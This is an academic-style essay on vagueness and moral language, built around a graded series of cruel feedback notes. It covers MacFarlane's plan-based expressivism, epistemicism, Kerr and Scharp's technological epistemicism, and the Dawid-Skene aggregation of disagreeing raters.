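MacFarlane's alternative comes from Allan Gibbard's work on moral language. According to Gibbard, someone who judges that she ought to pack now has a plan to pack, rather than recognising a special kind of fact. MacFarlane says something similar about "large". Applied to the feedback, his view is that a rater who knows exactly what version 50 says and judges it cruel thereby plans to count it, and everything harsher, as cruel. When she says so aloud, she proposes that the others adopt this plan too. If they accept, they can no longer put the boundary at 51, but they can still put it anywhere from 45 to 50, so she can still go on to count version 49 as cruel or not.

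Gibbard calls a plan that leaves nothing open a "hyperplan" and represents an ordinary plan by the set of hyperplans compatible with it. A traveller may have decided to go to Berlin without having decided whether to take the train or the bus. If she later decides on the bus, she hasn't changed her mind. Similarly, a rater who was undecided about version 50 and later counts it as cruel hasn't changed their mind.

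Plans and facts can be hard to separate. Suppose Ann sent the poet version 49, 50 or 51, but nobody remembers which, and every boundary from 45 to 51 is still open. Someone says that Ann's note was cruel. Accepting this rules out three of the 21 combinations of version and boundary: version 49 with a boundary at 50 or 51, and version 50 with a boundary at 51. Each of the three versions and seven boundaries is still possible. MacFarlane therefore represents the common ground as a set of pairs, each combining a way the world might be with a place where the boundary might go.

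The theory also explains why premise 2 of the sorites argument seems true. Nothing in the meaning of "cruel" forbids a line between versions 49 and 50, but it would almost always be unwise to propose one. MacFarlane compares this to college admissions. Officers who fix an exact cut-off score before reading the files may admit too many students or split a cluster of nearly identical applicants, so they do better to start with the clear cases. Once people have agreed to count version 50 as cruel, they will struggle to name a purpose for which the one adjective separating it from version 49 matters.

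MacFarlane argues that borderline cases call for decisions, citing how people talk about a medium-sized apple whose diameter they know. "We could count it as large" sounds natural, but "I can't tell whether it's large" sounds odd. If they compare it with a baseball of unknown size, "I can't tell whether it's as large as that baseball" sounds natural and "we could count it as being as large as that baseball" sounds odd. "Cruel" doesn't fit this pattern so well. A teacher who knows the poet and has read version 50 twice can naturally say that she can't tell whether it is cruel. "We could count it as cruel" sounds more like something an official would say when drafting a policy. Ordinary use of "cruel" therefore seems to support epistemicism, though an expressivist about morality could reply that the teacher is still working out what to disapprove of.

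### Weights on plans and probabilities of facts

MacFarlane's sets record which boundaries a rater has left open, but she may also lean towards some of them. We can add weights to describe how strongly each one attracts her:

| Boundary | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Version 50 is cruel on the first six boundaries, whose weights add up to 0.55, so this rater leans slightly towards yes, even though version 50 is not cruel on the boundary she is most drawn to.

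An epistemicist could read the same numbers as probabilities for where the hidden boundary is. If the boundary is at 48, the rater gave the correct location a probability of only 0.10, and an all-knowing adviser could correct her. But if the numbers describe her attraction to plans, the adviser has no boundary to report. He could tell her what each plan would lead to, but only a decision would raise one of the weights to 1. Settling on 48 would not show that her earlier weights had been inaccurate.

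MacFarlane takes another difference from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Suppose Sam is borderline tall, borderline bald, borderline smart and borderline funny. If his being tall, bald, smart and funny were independent unknown facts, each with a probability of one half, the probability that he was all four would be one in sixteen, and people should be fairly confident that he isn't all four. Schiffer observes that people are about as torn over whether he is all four as they are over each one.

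But weights that combine in the usual way also give one in sixteen. If they combined differently to fit Schiffer's observation, it would no longer be clear what the total of 0.55 means. MacFarlane's unweighted sets avoid the problem because they leave open both whether Sam is tall and whether he is all four, but they can't represent a leaning towards either answer. Schiffer's observation may also be unreliable, since people often overestimate the chance that several things are all true, and their reaction to Sam may just reflect that error.

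### What the rival theories get right

MacFarlane thinks several older theories are partly correct. Gottlob Frege told Giuseppe Peano in 1896 that logic has to treat a word without sharp limits as meaningless. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, objects that logic would then not apply to most scientific language. He agrees with Frege that the facts alone don't settle exactly what a vague word applies to, but he thinks the word still has a meaning, because it constrains people's plans as well as their beliefs.

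Supervaluationists are right to ask what holds on every boundary that remains open, but MacFarlane thinks they mistake acceptance for truth. It is strange for "version 50 is cruel or it is not" to be true when neither half is, but it is not strange to *accept* that Smith or Jones committed the murder without accepting that it was Smith or that it was Jones. The change also affects what people may say. Presumably nobody should assert a borderline statement if it isn't true, but if it is only not yet accepted, asserting it is a normal way to get it accepted.

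On MacFarlane's view, a vague word's meaning stays the same and only the plans change. Contextualists, who think that the word's range shifts as people use it, are right that such words are flexible. But if "red" changed its meaning from one patch to the next, it would be inappropriate to point along a row of patches and say "this one is red, and this one is too".

He agrees with epistemicists that some boundaries are unknown. If a supervisor holds up an apple and calls it small, every smaller apple now counts as small, although nobody has measured the apple she held up. This unknown boundary is harmless because a ruler would reveal it. He objects only to boundaries that would remain unknown to someone who knew every speaker's intentions, everything said so far and the size of every apple.

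He can also keep classical logic and a form of bivalence. In the everyday sense of "true", whether "version 50 is cruel" is true depends on a plan in the same way as whether version 50 is cruel. Williamson's platitudes therefore hold, and an undecided rater can accept that the statement is either true or false without accepting either answer. This is a neater reply to the argument from truth than Fine's, since Fine has to deny that the platitudes hold for what he takes to be the ordinary notion of truth.

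The view works best for small conversations. Two people sorting apples can keep track of which apples they have called large. But a rater judging 100 versions of the feedback alone has heard people talk about cruelty all her life, and even she may be unclear about which plans she has ruled out, so higher-order vagueness returns.

### Moral judgements and their truth

So far the plans have been about how to use a word. Moral expressivists, including Gibbard, say that to judge an act wrong is to disapprove of it, or to plan not to do it. If they are right, the teacher who asks whether she may send version 50 is undecided about whether to send it, not about how to use "permissible". MacFarlane's theory does not depend on moral expressivism. He thinks even a realist about which things are better than others should treat the threshold for "good" as something to be decided.

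Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, doubts that expressivists can describe the teacher's state of mind. His own example is a community jar of 5,000 pennies. Taking one is fine and taking 3,000 is wrong, but some numbers in between are borderline. Tom watches Jessica take a borderline number. If he disapproves weakly, he may just think the act slightly wrong. Indifference doesn't fit either, because people care a great deal about some borderline cases, such as those in debates about abortion. Baima also considers refraining from judgement, but thinks this amounts to uncertainty, which he argues expressivists cannot explain. An unsettled plan seems a better answer, because someone can be torn about whether to leave a job, and care enormously about it, without being uncertain of any fact.

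Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, raises a different problem. The main theories of vagueness all say that borderline sentences differ from clear ones in their truth status. They may be neither true nor false, true to a degree, indeterminate, unknowably true or false, or even both true and false. Expressivists usually say that calling "lying is wrong" true is just another way of saying that lying is wrong. This works for clear cases, but it makes most of these options difficult:

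- It rules out truth-value gaps, because it leads straight to Williamson's contradiction.
- It turns "it is half true that Darryl may look away for 30 seconds" into "Darryl may, to degree one half, look away for 30 seconds", but permissibility does not come in degrees.
- It allows for indeterminate sentences only if expressivists can first explain what moral indeterminacy is.

Expressivists have a different problem with unknowable moral truths. They typically explain "I might be mistaken" as the thought that I would judge differently if I were better informed or more coherent. This allows for truths I haven't reached, but it isn't obvious that it allows for truths nobody could reach. Many expressivists also argue for their view from the stable meaning of moral words, while Williamson's explanation of ignorance requires those words to be plastic. Expressivists could accommodate contradictions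 most easily, but Gamester sets that option aside because it would put many philosophers off.

He solves the problem by first asking what someone *thinks* when she thinks that a moral question is indeterminate. He answers that she thinks inquiry can't settle it, because the non-moral facts don't warrant a verdict either way, given the correct moral principles. No further fact would help in Darryl's case, which makes it different from ordinary ignorance. Batman, for example, may be unable to say whether pressing the Joker's button would be wrong because he doesn't know whether it is connected to explosives, but the facts do settle the matter.

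Gamester next proposes a theory of when such a judgement is correct. Suppose a person keeps changing her moral outlook in ways she counts as improvements, for example by learning more or removing inconsistencies. A verdict is *stable* if it would survive every further improvement. On this theory, an answer is determinately right if it is the only stable verdict available to any reasonable inquirer. If no verdict becomes stable, or if reasonable people would reach opposite stable verdicts, the question is indeterminate.

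An expressivist can connect this to truth in several ways. If she says that only determinately right sentences are true, borderline moral sentences are neither true nor false. She would have to give up the idea that calling a sentence true adds nothing to it.

### Whether resistance to inquiry separates the views

Epistemicists also expect inquiry to leave borderline questions unsettled, so people's failure to settle them doesn't favour expressivism over epistemicism. Gamester even shows how an expressivist could allow for unknowable answers. Perhaps the only stable verdict is the one people would reach if they happened to have true beliefs about non-moral facts that nobody can know. He finds this idea unappealing because Darryl's case still seems borderline when we imagine knowing every non-moral detail.

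The theories differ more clearly about what would follow if inquiry succeeded. Suppose every reasonable person who kept improving her outlook would settle permanently on the view that the teacher may not send version 50. On Gamester's theory, this answer is then determinately right, and he sees no reason to suspect that all of these people might be wrong. An epistemicist can take that possibility seriously, since even the best human judgement might misplace the boundary by one version. But nobody can carry inquiry that far, so we can't use this difference to test the theories.

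The theories also differ about what happens when someone just decides. Suppose the teacher gives up looking for the answer and resolves not to send the note. An epistemicist will say that her verdict may still be false, while an expressivist will say that she has only made an unsettled plan firmer. People worry about having got a borderline moral question wrong, but they hardly ever worry like this about apples. This suggests that they think moral questions have answers, but it is weak evidence that the answers exist, because an expressivist can interpret the worry as a sense that one's outlook could still improve.

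Resistance to inquiry is also broader than vagueness. The two raters described earlier disagreed about whether honest criticism can ever be cruel. If both are reasonable and neither would ever give way, their dispute is indeterminate on Gamester's theory, even though neither hesitates and they may be discussing version 70. He intends the theory to cover more than vagueness, including conflicts between values that can't be compared. He also admits that it may imply too much indeterminacy, and suggests counting fewer outlooks as reasonable. The theory's results would then depend heavily on who counts as reasonable, which he deliberately leaves open.

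### Two raters who disagree

Suppose one rater says that version 50 is cruel, another says it isn't, and they agree on all the other facts. On MacFarlane's view, they have incompatible plans and each is proposing her own. In *Word and Plan*, MacFarlane (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a fan of brutalist architecture calls a building beautiful and a traditionalist says it isn't. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell have argued that such people may mean different things by "beautiful" and be disagreeing about how to use the word. MacFarlane doubts that any interesting disagreement works like this. He thinks the two mean the same thing, and that making an assertion already involves proposing a way to use words.

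An expressivist who keeps classical logic can say that neither rater is at fault, since neither has missed a fact about where cruelty begins, but she can't deny that one of them has said something false. A rater who counts version 50 as cruel has to call the other's statement false, because on MacFarlane's view her use of "true" and "false" follows her plan. A third rater who hasn't decided can't say which of them is wrong, but she accepts that version 50 either is cruel or is not, so she must also accept that one of them has said something false. If the expressivist instead uses Gamester's framework to introduce truth-value gaps, neither rater has said anything true, which was Wright's complaint about gaps.

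A plan can also be unwise. If the two raters are choosing feedback for a school of nine-year-olds, the one who wants to allow version 50 may realise that this would hurt children for no benefit. She would then have a good reason to change her plan, without having discovered where cruelty begins. Such reasons could well persuade both raters to put the boundary below 50, but they may not favour 47 over 48.

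## Whether complete data on usage would reveal the boundary

The name "epistemicism" usually covers two claims, that "cruel" has a sharp boundary and that nobody can find out where it is. MacFarlane points out that these claims are independent. Someone could believe the boundary exists and still expect a computer with complete records of how people use the word to find it.

The argument from truth supports only the first claim. Williamson bases the second on the margin for error, which depends on raters failing to notice small changes in usage. A computer with complete records would detect those changes, so his explanation leaves open whether it could find the boundary.

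### What a more powerful mind could know

Williamson leaves open whether some possible mind could know where the boundary lies. In his 1994 book he imagines a man whose exact measurements make him a borderline case of "thin", and a being with greater cognitive powers than any we can imagine. He sees no special reason to assert or deny that this being could know whether the man is thin. A borderline case for us need not be one for the being. Yli-Vakkuri (2016) likewise describes the obstacle to knowledge as facing us and "creatures relevantly like us".

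Williamson adds that the abilities of creatures outside the speech community are irrelevant. But if the being knew that version 50 is cruel and said so in English, people could presumably learn it by listening, as they learn most things, and they would remain ignorant only while they had no such being to ask.

But it is not obvious what the being would say. Williamson once argued for sharp boundaries by imagining a group of cooperative omniscient speakers. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, gives a simplified version in which someone shows them an object and tells them to say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all obey, either they all say "yes" or none do. So if they judged a whole sorites series, they would all stop saying "yes" at the same point.

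Dorr objects that when the object is a borderline heap, a speaker who clearly says "yes" is a borderline case of someone who has obeyed. Even an omniscient person can't do better, and different cooperative people might respond to the awkward instruction differently. In *Vagueness and the mind of God*, Hawthorne (2005) suggests that a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker's "yes" to change gradually along the series until it is definitely no longer a "yes". Dorr doubts that mumbling a borderline "yes" would help, because nothing links it to a borderline heap.

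The same problem would arise with a very capable computer. If it first answered "cruel" at version 48, we would still need to know whether it had found a boundary there or just had to start somewhere. Agreement between several computers wouldn't settle this if their developers had trained them in the same way.

### Four barriers to finding the boundary

Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, argue that technology is making the boundaries of words knowable. Companies such as Google and Facebook already record a huge amount of what people say and do, and machine learning can find patterns in it. Kerr and Scharp take the epistemicist's "nobody can know" to mean that humans lack the technology, in the sense in which it was impossible for Leibniz to use Microsoft Word. They find four reasons in Williamson's work for thinking that we can't locate a boundary:

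- Nobody knows how everyone uses the word.
- People could easily have used it slightly differently, and then the boundary would have been elsewhere.
- Nobody knows how usage determines the boundary.
- Usage contains mistakes. For example, people misjudge how thin a man is or how thin men normally are, and they may all err in the same direction.

Collecting more data only removes the first of these barriers. In response to the others, Kerr and Scharp argue that Williamson counts far too much as relevant usage. Linguists test theories of meaning against a fairly narrow range of judgements. David Dowty and his colleagues mention synonymy, entailment and contradiction in particular. (Judith Tonhauser and Lisa Matthewson, whose account Kerr and Scharp prefer, allow more kinds of evidence.) One judgement about entailment is that "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" entails "he buttered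 the bread in the kitchen". Donald Davidson explained this entailment by taking both sentences to describe an event, and his theory became influential partly because it gets such entailments right.

If only judgements like these matter, the remaining barriers look much less serious. Linguists already know how usage bears on meaning, since they know which evidence counts for or against their theories. A word's meaning would change only if something drastic happened to its usage, such as a community accepting "Heather broke the window" but not "the window broke", and not if a few people changed their minds about a few cases. Mistakes would not matter either, because someone who mistakes a window for a door still accepts the right entailments.

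### Whether entailments fix where "cruel" begins

Competent speakers judging the feedback will agree that a cruel note is a note, that no note is both cruel and not cruel, and that if one version is cruel, a harsher but otherwise identical version is cruel too. These judgements hold whether "cruel" begins at version 45 or version 51. A linguist with a perfect record of them would therefore have no reason to prefer either boundary. Fine required every admissible precisification to preserve connections of this kind, so these connections can't help us choose between precisifications.

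This also explains why Kerr and Scharp find meaning so stable. Their evidence doesn't concern particular versions, so it stays the same when someone changes their verdict on version 50. They do sometimes include "patterns of classification" in the relevant usage, and which notes people call cruel does bear on where cruelty begins. Including those patterns, though, brings raters' verdicts back into the data, along with their small shifts and mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to identify, such as misreading "not without promise". But if an informed and careful rater says that version 47 is cruel, nobody can tell whether she is mistaken without knowing whether it is cruel.

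Kerr and Scharp anticipate part of this objection, that Davidson's kind of evidence reveals the logical structure of sentences but not the boundaries of words. They reply that his theory and its successors assign each predicate a determinate extension, the set of things it applies to. They therefore see no difference between the knowledge Williamson rules out and the knowledge a successful semantic theory provides. But a linguist can assume that "cruel" has some extension, and use that assumption to explain how the word combines with others, without knowing which notes are in it.

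Kerr and Scharp discuss the linguist Christopher Kennedy, whose theory has sharp cut-offs. Kennedy wrote in 2011 that changes in speakers' dispositions can move the cut-offs in ways "too complicated to calculate". Kerr and Scharp answer that this may only have been true in 2011. More computing power would help if people knew which calculation to perform.

Kerr and Scharp have a better answer to another objection. A person may know that 1453 was before 1460 without knowing that Constantinople fell before 1460, because he doesn't know that it fell in 1453. Similarly, a linguist might know that version 50 belongs to some set without knowing that it is cruel. They reply that if, according to the semantic theory, "cruel" applies to exactly the members of that set, she can infer that version 50 is cruel. That is correct, but she still needs evidence that the theory specifies the right set and not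 one that starts a version later.

### One curve, four boundaries

Suppose, then, that verdicts on particular cases do count, and that a computer has all of them. Every competent speaker of English has read all 100 versions with the same background information. The share who say "cruel" is 49 per cent for version 48, 52 per cent for version 49 and 55 per cent for version 50. It reaches 65 per cent at version 54, 68 per cent at version 55 and 97 per cent at version 80, and from version 93 onwards everyone says yes. We can drop the earlier supposition that the boundary is at 48, since the question is whether the computer could work it out. The answer depends on the rule it uses:

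| Rule: a version is cruel if | First cruel version | Version 50 |
|---|---|---|
| more than half of speakers say so | 49 | cruel |
| at least two-thirds of speakers say so | 55 | not cruel |
| every speaker says so | 93 | not cruel |
| most experienced writing teachers say so | 61 | not cruel |

We can't choose between these rules by collecting more ratings of the same kind. If 55 of 100 randomly chosen raters call version 50 cruel, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so we couldn't be confident that most speakers would call it cruel. If 55 per cent of a million raters did, the margin would be about a tenth of a point. We would then know that most speakers call version 50 cruel, but not whether a majority is enough to make it cruel.

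Clear cases count against the unanimity rule, under which version 80 is not cruel because three people in a hundred deny that it is, perhaps by mistake. But they can't decide between the majority rule and the two-thirds rule, which agree about versions 20 and 80 and differ only over versions 49 to 54, where nobody has an independent way to check. Someone who defers to experts instead has to choose the experts, and child psychologists might put the boundary at 44 rather than 61.

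Asking speakers which rule they follow may not settle the boundary, because they might split 60 to 40 in favour of the majority rule, and we would need a rule for interpreting that vote too. Statistical models that infer a true label from the votes also have to assume how the label relates to the votes.

It is also unclear whose usage should be in the records. Williamson doesn't rule out that the relevant community is sometimes a single person. British and American speakers could have slightly different curves, and so could people who learned the word in 1950 and people who learned it in 2020. Pooling these groups would give one boundary and separating them would give several, and we can't determine from the records which to do.

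### What follows for Williamson

Williamson would reject all four rules as general accounts of truth. He denies that we can reduce a statement's truth conditions to statistics of assent and dissent. He says the line between truth and falsity need not fall where agreement becomes unanimous or where a majority begins. He thinks use may determine meaning in a way too chaotic for anyone to survey.

He does hold that meaning can't differ unless use does, but Keefe compares this to requiring that identical exam scripts receive the same mark, which doesn't determine the pass mark. Every rule in the table meets the requirement, because each gives the same boundary whenever the complete set of verdicts is the same.

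The four rules are therefore a bigger problem for Kerr and Scharp, who need a rule that people could discover, than for Williamson, who only needs there to be a correct determination of some kind, however complicated. In *What makes it a heap?*, Williamson (1996) says that much of the resistance to epistemicism comes from the idea that all truths are accessible from truths in a certain sort of language. Anyone who assumes that complete records must reveal the boundary seems to rely on a similar idea. Still, this defence gives no new reason to believe in the boundary, because someone who thinks that usage leaves it unset would expect exactly the same records.

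A computer with the correct rule could overcome the margin for error, because if the boundary had been elsewhere, its answer would have been different too. Dorr similarly asks whether we really lack a method of judging borderline colours, such as whether chartreuse is yellow, that would still avoid error if usage had been slightly different. Data on usage could be part of such a method, but people would also need to know that the rule was correct and that they could not easily have adopted a wrong one.

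Nobody knows what would count as confirming such a rule. As Wright points out, we don't even have a clear idea of what it would be to locate a boundary, and data on usage would not give us that idea.

The square roots of minus one are an even purer example of complete usage failing to settle what a term refers to. Algebra treats the two roots, *i* and −*i*, symmetrically, so if mathematicians had always used "*i*" for the other root, every equation in their textbooks would have looked the same. Dorr, who credits the example to Robert Brandom, lists it as a possible difficulty for Williamson's tie-breaker for balanced usage. The tie-breaker can make "version 50 is cruel" false, but it can't settle which root a mathematician is talking about.

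Records of usage may be even less useful for "permissible" if it is a stable term, or if Abasnezhad is right to doubt that linguistic data can conclusively settle where a moral term applies. A computer could then have everyone's votes on the teacher's dilemma and be no closer to determining whether she may send version 50.

### The Ultimate Dictionary

Kerr and Scharp also argue from a thought experiment. Someone wonders whether a wall is mauve, opens an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary" and points her phone at the wall. The app takes account of the lighting and the conversation, and identifies the wall as lavender. They stress that this app is imaginary, but they think that it is technologically possible and that epistemicists have to explain why it would be impossible.

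They suggest that the app could use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Suppose people correctly identify photos of cats 90 per cent of the time and a classifier does so 95 per cent of the time. People could then learn from the classifier whether a photo has a cat in it. But someone must already know which test photos contain cats to calculate these percentages. The developers of version 50 have people's votes but no separate record of the correct answers to check them against.

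Kerr and Scharp take their main real-world example from botany. Botanists in Nanjing labelled the plants in an arboretum and published the data, and researchers have used similar collections to train programs that classify plants better than many experts. Kerr and Scharp then imagine a plant that nobody can classify, although experts know its genetics and biochemistry. They suppose that a program trained on experts' labels identifies it as an orchid, and conclude that the word "orchid" has become less vague.

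In Kerr and Scharp's story, however, the plant is an orchid from the start. They also say that if a botanist had labelled an orchid as something else, both she and any app that followed her would have been mistaken. This makes sense if being an orchid depends on more than what botanists call an orchid. The plant then looks like one of Sorensen's relative borderline cases, which a better method can settle. To show that version 50 is like this, Kerr and Scharp would need some comparable fact about cruelty that the votes track.

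The app might instead use an "artificial theorist", a program that constructs scientific theories from data. Such programs have inferred equations of motion from objects' positions and speeds, and researchers can check those equations against the objects' later movements. To check a theory of how usage fixes boundaries, researchers would need to know some of the boundaries already.

A few examples of terms with known boundaries are available. In LSE's *Thinking precisely about vagueness* (2014), Anna Mahtani mentions that, for UK tax purposes, a "heavy goods vehicle" is one with a maximum weight above 3,500 kilograms. A computer could easily find this boundary because officials chose it and wrote it down. But examples like this would mainly teach it to look for an official decision, and nobody has made one about "cruel".

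### Predicting a rating and knowing the answer

Parts of the imaginary app now exist. In *VAQUUM* (2025), people used a slider to rate how appropriate statements with words like "few" and "many" were for images of objects. The study then tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on the same kind of judgement. The number of objects mattered, as did how much of the image they filled and how large such objects normally are. The models followed human patterns to some extent, and those trained to follow instructions generally did better.

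A perfect score on this test would mean that a model judged statements as people do. It would not show where "many" begins, because the researchers compared the models with human ratings, not with a list of correct boundaries. A lawyer might likewise predict that a jury will split eight to four without knowing whether the defendant committed the crime. How closely the models agreed with people also varied with how the researchers elicited the models' judgements, so using a model to locate a boundary would require choosing a method of questioning as well as a threshold.

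*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) examines how Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, turns ten words of intensity into numbers. The model "compresses" the words, meaning that differences between them affect the numbers less than the intended ordering suggests. The paper does not yet include a human comparison, but it notes that if people compress the words in the same way, the pattern may reflect ambiguity in English rather than a limitation of the model.

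That comparison would be useful, but it could only show whether the model uses the words roughly as people do. The task also forces the model to choose. If someone asks it to increase a budget "slightly" and it adds 4 per cent, its choice is not a claim that 4 per cent counts as "slightly" and 5 per cent does not. MacFarlane's account of vagueness fits this kind of answer well, because the model has to settle on a use of the word before it can act on the request.

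### Technological epistemicism and explanations

If the Ultimate Dictionary worked, epistemicists who think that vagueness requires permanent ignorance would have to say that it had ended vagueness. Kerr and Scharp think it would be better to say that the words had been vague all along and that these epistemicists were wrong to think the ignorance was permanent. They call this view "technological epistemicism". It holds that vagueness is ignorance of sharp boundaries, but that people can reduce that ignorance with better data and better theories of meaning.

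They don't claim to know that technological epistemicism is true. They suspect that there are several kinds of vagueness and that it may describe only one of them. In the feedback example, usage might already settle that version 46 is not cruel, though nobody has worked this out yet, but leave version 48 unsettled. This is more plausible than the view that technology could settle every case. But if an app answered yes or no about all 100 versions, people couldn't tell from its answers whether a boundary had been discovered or merely chosen.

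Slightly reducing the vagueness of one word does not seem enough to refute epistemicism, though Kerr and Scharp say it would be. If better data showed that version 45 is not cruel, an epistemicist could reply that people had been wrong about where the unknowable cases begin, since she already thinks the edge of the borderline zone is hard to find. To refute her, the data would have to settle a case that, according to her theory, nobody could settle.

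Finally, Kerr and Scharp argue that people won't learn from the app unless it can explain its answers, because knowledge requires belief and people won't believe unexplained answers. They imagine a hospital that uses an algorithm to decide to treat one patient and leave another to die. The second patient's family won't accept "the algorithm said so" and will want to know the reasons for this particular decision. Kerr and Scharp suggest that an app could answer such questions with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's prediction.

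Suppose a model gives an average piece of feedback a cruelty score of 0.30 and version 50 a score of 0.55. SHAP might attribute 0.15 of the difference to a mocking adjective, 0.06 to the lack of useful advice and 0.04 to the poet's being a beginner. This would help a teacher who wanted to revise the note. But one developer could use the model in an app that labels feedback "cruel" above 0.50, and another could set the limit at 0.67. Both apps would give her the same explanation of the score, but only the first would label version 50 "cruel".

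## Learning from yes-or-no ratings when raters split

Developers need a model that scores feedback before they can choose a limit such as 0.50 or 0.67, and to train one they have to turn the raters' answers into labels. The simplest method is majority vote, but this gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to weight raters differently without an answer key. They had medical records in mind, where measurement errors affect many entries and the patient's "true" response may be unavailable.

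### A hidden label and an error rate for each rater

Their model assumes that every item has a latent true label, a single correct answer behind the differing ratings. It also gives each rater her own error rates. For a yes-or-no question, these are how often she says yes when the right answer is yes and how often she says yes when it is no. Suppose a rater says yes to 90 per cent of cruel versions and 20 per cent of the others. Her yes then multiplies the odds that a version is cruel by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and her no divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8.

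If the developers knew the true labels, they could find the error rates by counting. If they knew the error rates, they could work out how probable each label is. They know neither, so they alternate between the two. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, which documents software for combining crowd workers' answers, describes the two steps that repeat:

1. Make a first guess at each label, for example from the share of yes votes.
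2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate every rater's error rates from them.
3. Use the error rates, and the overall proportion of cruel versions, to recalculate the probability that each version is cruel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this method slow but sure. It gives more weight to raters who usually agree with the rest and less to those who answer at random.

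We can't determine from the votes alone which hidden label is which, though. The votes would be just as probable if we swapped the hidden labels "cruel" and "not cruel" and supposed that most raters were usually wrong, so the developers have to assume that raters are mostly right.

### Why a close vote counts against the model

Suppose that the hundred raters of version 50 judge independently, that each is right 70 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct, and that "cruel" and "not cruel" were equally probable before the vote. Each yes multiplies the odds of "cruel" by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each no divides them by the same amount. The 45 noes cancel 45 of the yeses, which leaves ten:

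odds of "cruel" = (7/3)^(55 − 45) = (7/3)^10 ≈ 4,800 to 1

That is a probability of 99.98 per cent. Ten raters who all said yes would have produced exactly the same odds.

A nearly even vote looks like implausibly strong evidence here because the calculation assumes that each rater is right 70 per cent of the time. A hundred such raters should give about 70 yeses if version 50 is cruel and about 30 if it isn't. Either way, a vote as close as 55 to 45 would happen only about once in 900 times. If the raters answered by coin toss, it would happen 73 per cent of the time. So a developer who sees this vote should doubt that her raters are 70 per cent accurate before she believes the odds.

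People's accuracy depends heavily on the case. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, had five trained annotators label each of 3,901 short texts. At least four of the five gave the intended label for 99.4 per cent of the texts. Independent raters who were right 70 per cent of the time would have done so for only about 53 per cent, so these annotators must have been right roughly 97 per cent of the time. *HateCheck* then removed the 22 texts with less agreement, and others built from the same templates. This is a sensible way to make a test with clear answers, but it leaves out cases like version 50, where the same annotators might do no better than chance.

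The original model has no term for an item's difficulty, but later models add one. Suppose such a model estimates the raters' accuracy on version 50 at 52 per cent. The odds fall to (0.52/0.48)^10, or about 2.2 to 1, and the probability of "cruel" falls to 69 per cent. This looks more sensible, but nobody can check whether the accuracy is 52 per cent or 48. At 48 per cent, the same vote makes it 69 per cent probable that version 50 is *not* cruel. This should not surprise epistemicists, who think that people who judge correctly so close to the boundary are lucky. On their view, there is little reason to trust the majority there.

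The raters' independence matters as much as their accuracy. Suppose the hundred raters consist of twenty groups of five colleagues who always vote alike. The vote is then effectively 11 to 9, and even with 70 per cent accuracy the odds are only (7/3)^2, or 5.4 to 1. People who learned a word from the same sources may well share their mistakes about it.

The model also has to treat a rater who draws the line elsewhere as making errors. Suppose 60 raters say yes from version 40 upwards, the other 40 say yes only from version 60 upwards, and nobody ever hesitates. If the calculation starts from the majority verdict, it puts the boundary at 40, and the smaller group appears to miss 20 of the 61 cruel versions. If the group sizes were reversed, the boundary would be at 60, and the raters who say yes from version 40 would appear to be making the mistakes.

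This method fits epistemicism best, because it needs one correct answer for every version. But the method doesn't require that answer to be unknowable, and in medicine a better test might reveal it. A moral realist who thinks that "permissible" stands for one exact property could also use the method. Someone who thinks that usage doesn't settle where the boundary is can still use it to catch raters' mistakes in clear cases. But for version 50, she would have to say that the 69 per cent is not the probability of anything, or treat the hidden label as a prediction of what the raters would eventually agree on.

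She could also add a third hidden label, "borderline", since the model works for any number of categories. If raters say yes to borderline versions half the time, a vote of exactly 55 yes to 45 no is about 88 times as probable for a borderline version as for a cruel one that raters judge with 70 per cent accuracy. But every version must then be either borderline or not, so the point where the borderline versions begin becomes another hidden fact.

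### Predicting the split, or each rater

According to Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), researchers in language technology have recognised for more than twenty years that the assumption that every text has a single correct reading is only a convenient idealisation. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked this assumption in a 2015 article subtitled "Crowd truth and the seven myths of human annotation". Mitchell Gordon and colleagues argued in 2021 that the usual measures of a model's performance should be corrected for disagreement between raters, and in 2022 Barbara Plank reviewed how such disagreement affects data, modelling and evaluation. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, the organisers called training on merged labels "obviously inappropriate" for subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language.

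In the first of two tasks in the 2025 competition that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, a system had to predict the distribution of raters' answers, called a "soft label". For version 50, that is 55 per cent yes and 45 per cent no. A prediction of 70 per cent yes would be out by 0.15 on each answer, for a total distance of 0.30. In one of the four datasets, raters judged whether the replies in 18,778 online exchanges in nine languages were ironic. The best system had an average distance of 0.422 there, so its predicted share of yeses was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Always predicting the most common pattern gave an error of about 26 points.

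The best system therefore seems only slightly better than guessing without reading the exchange, though some of the error comes from chance because each exchange had only about five raters on average. If exactly half of all raters would find a reply ironic, someone who predicted 50% would still miss the share in a sample of five by about 19 percentage points on average.

The second task was to predict what each rater would say. On the irony data, the best system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for always giving the most frequent answer. Results were much better on two small datasets in which the same four people had judged every item and explained their answers. In one of these, raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the best system cut the error from 34.5 to 12.4 per cent. The leading systems on these two datasets used the raters' explanations,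 so it is hard to know how well they would have done without them. Every rater in the test data was also in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people.

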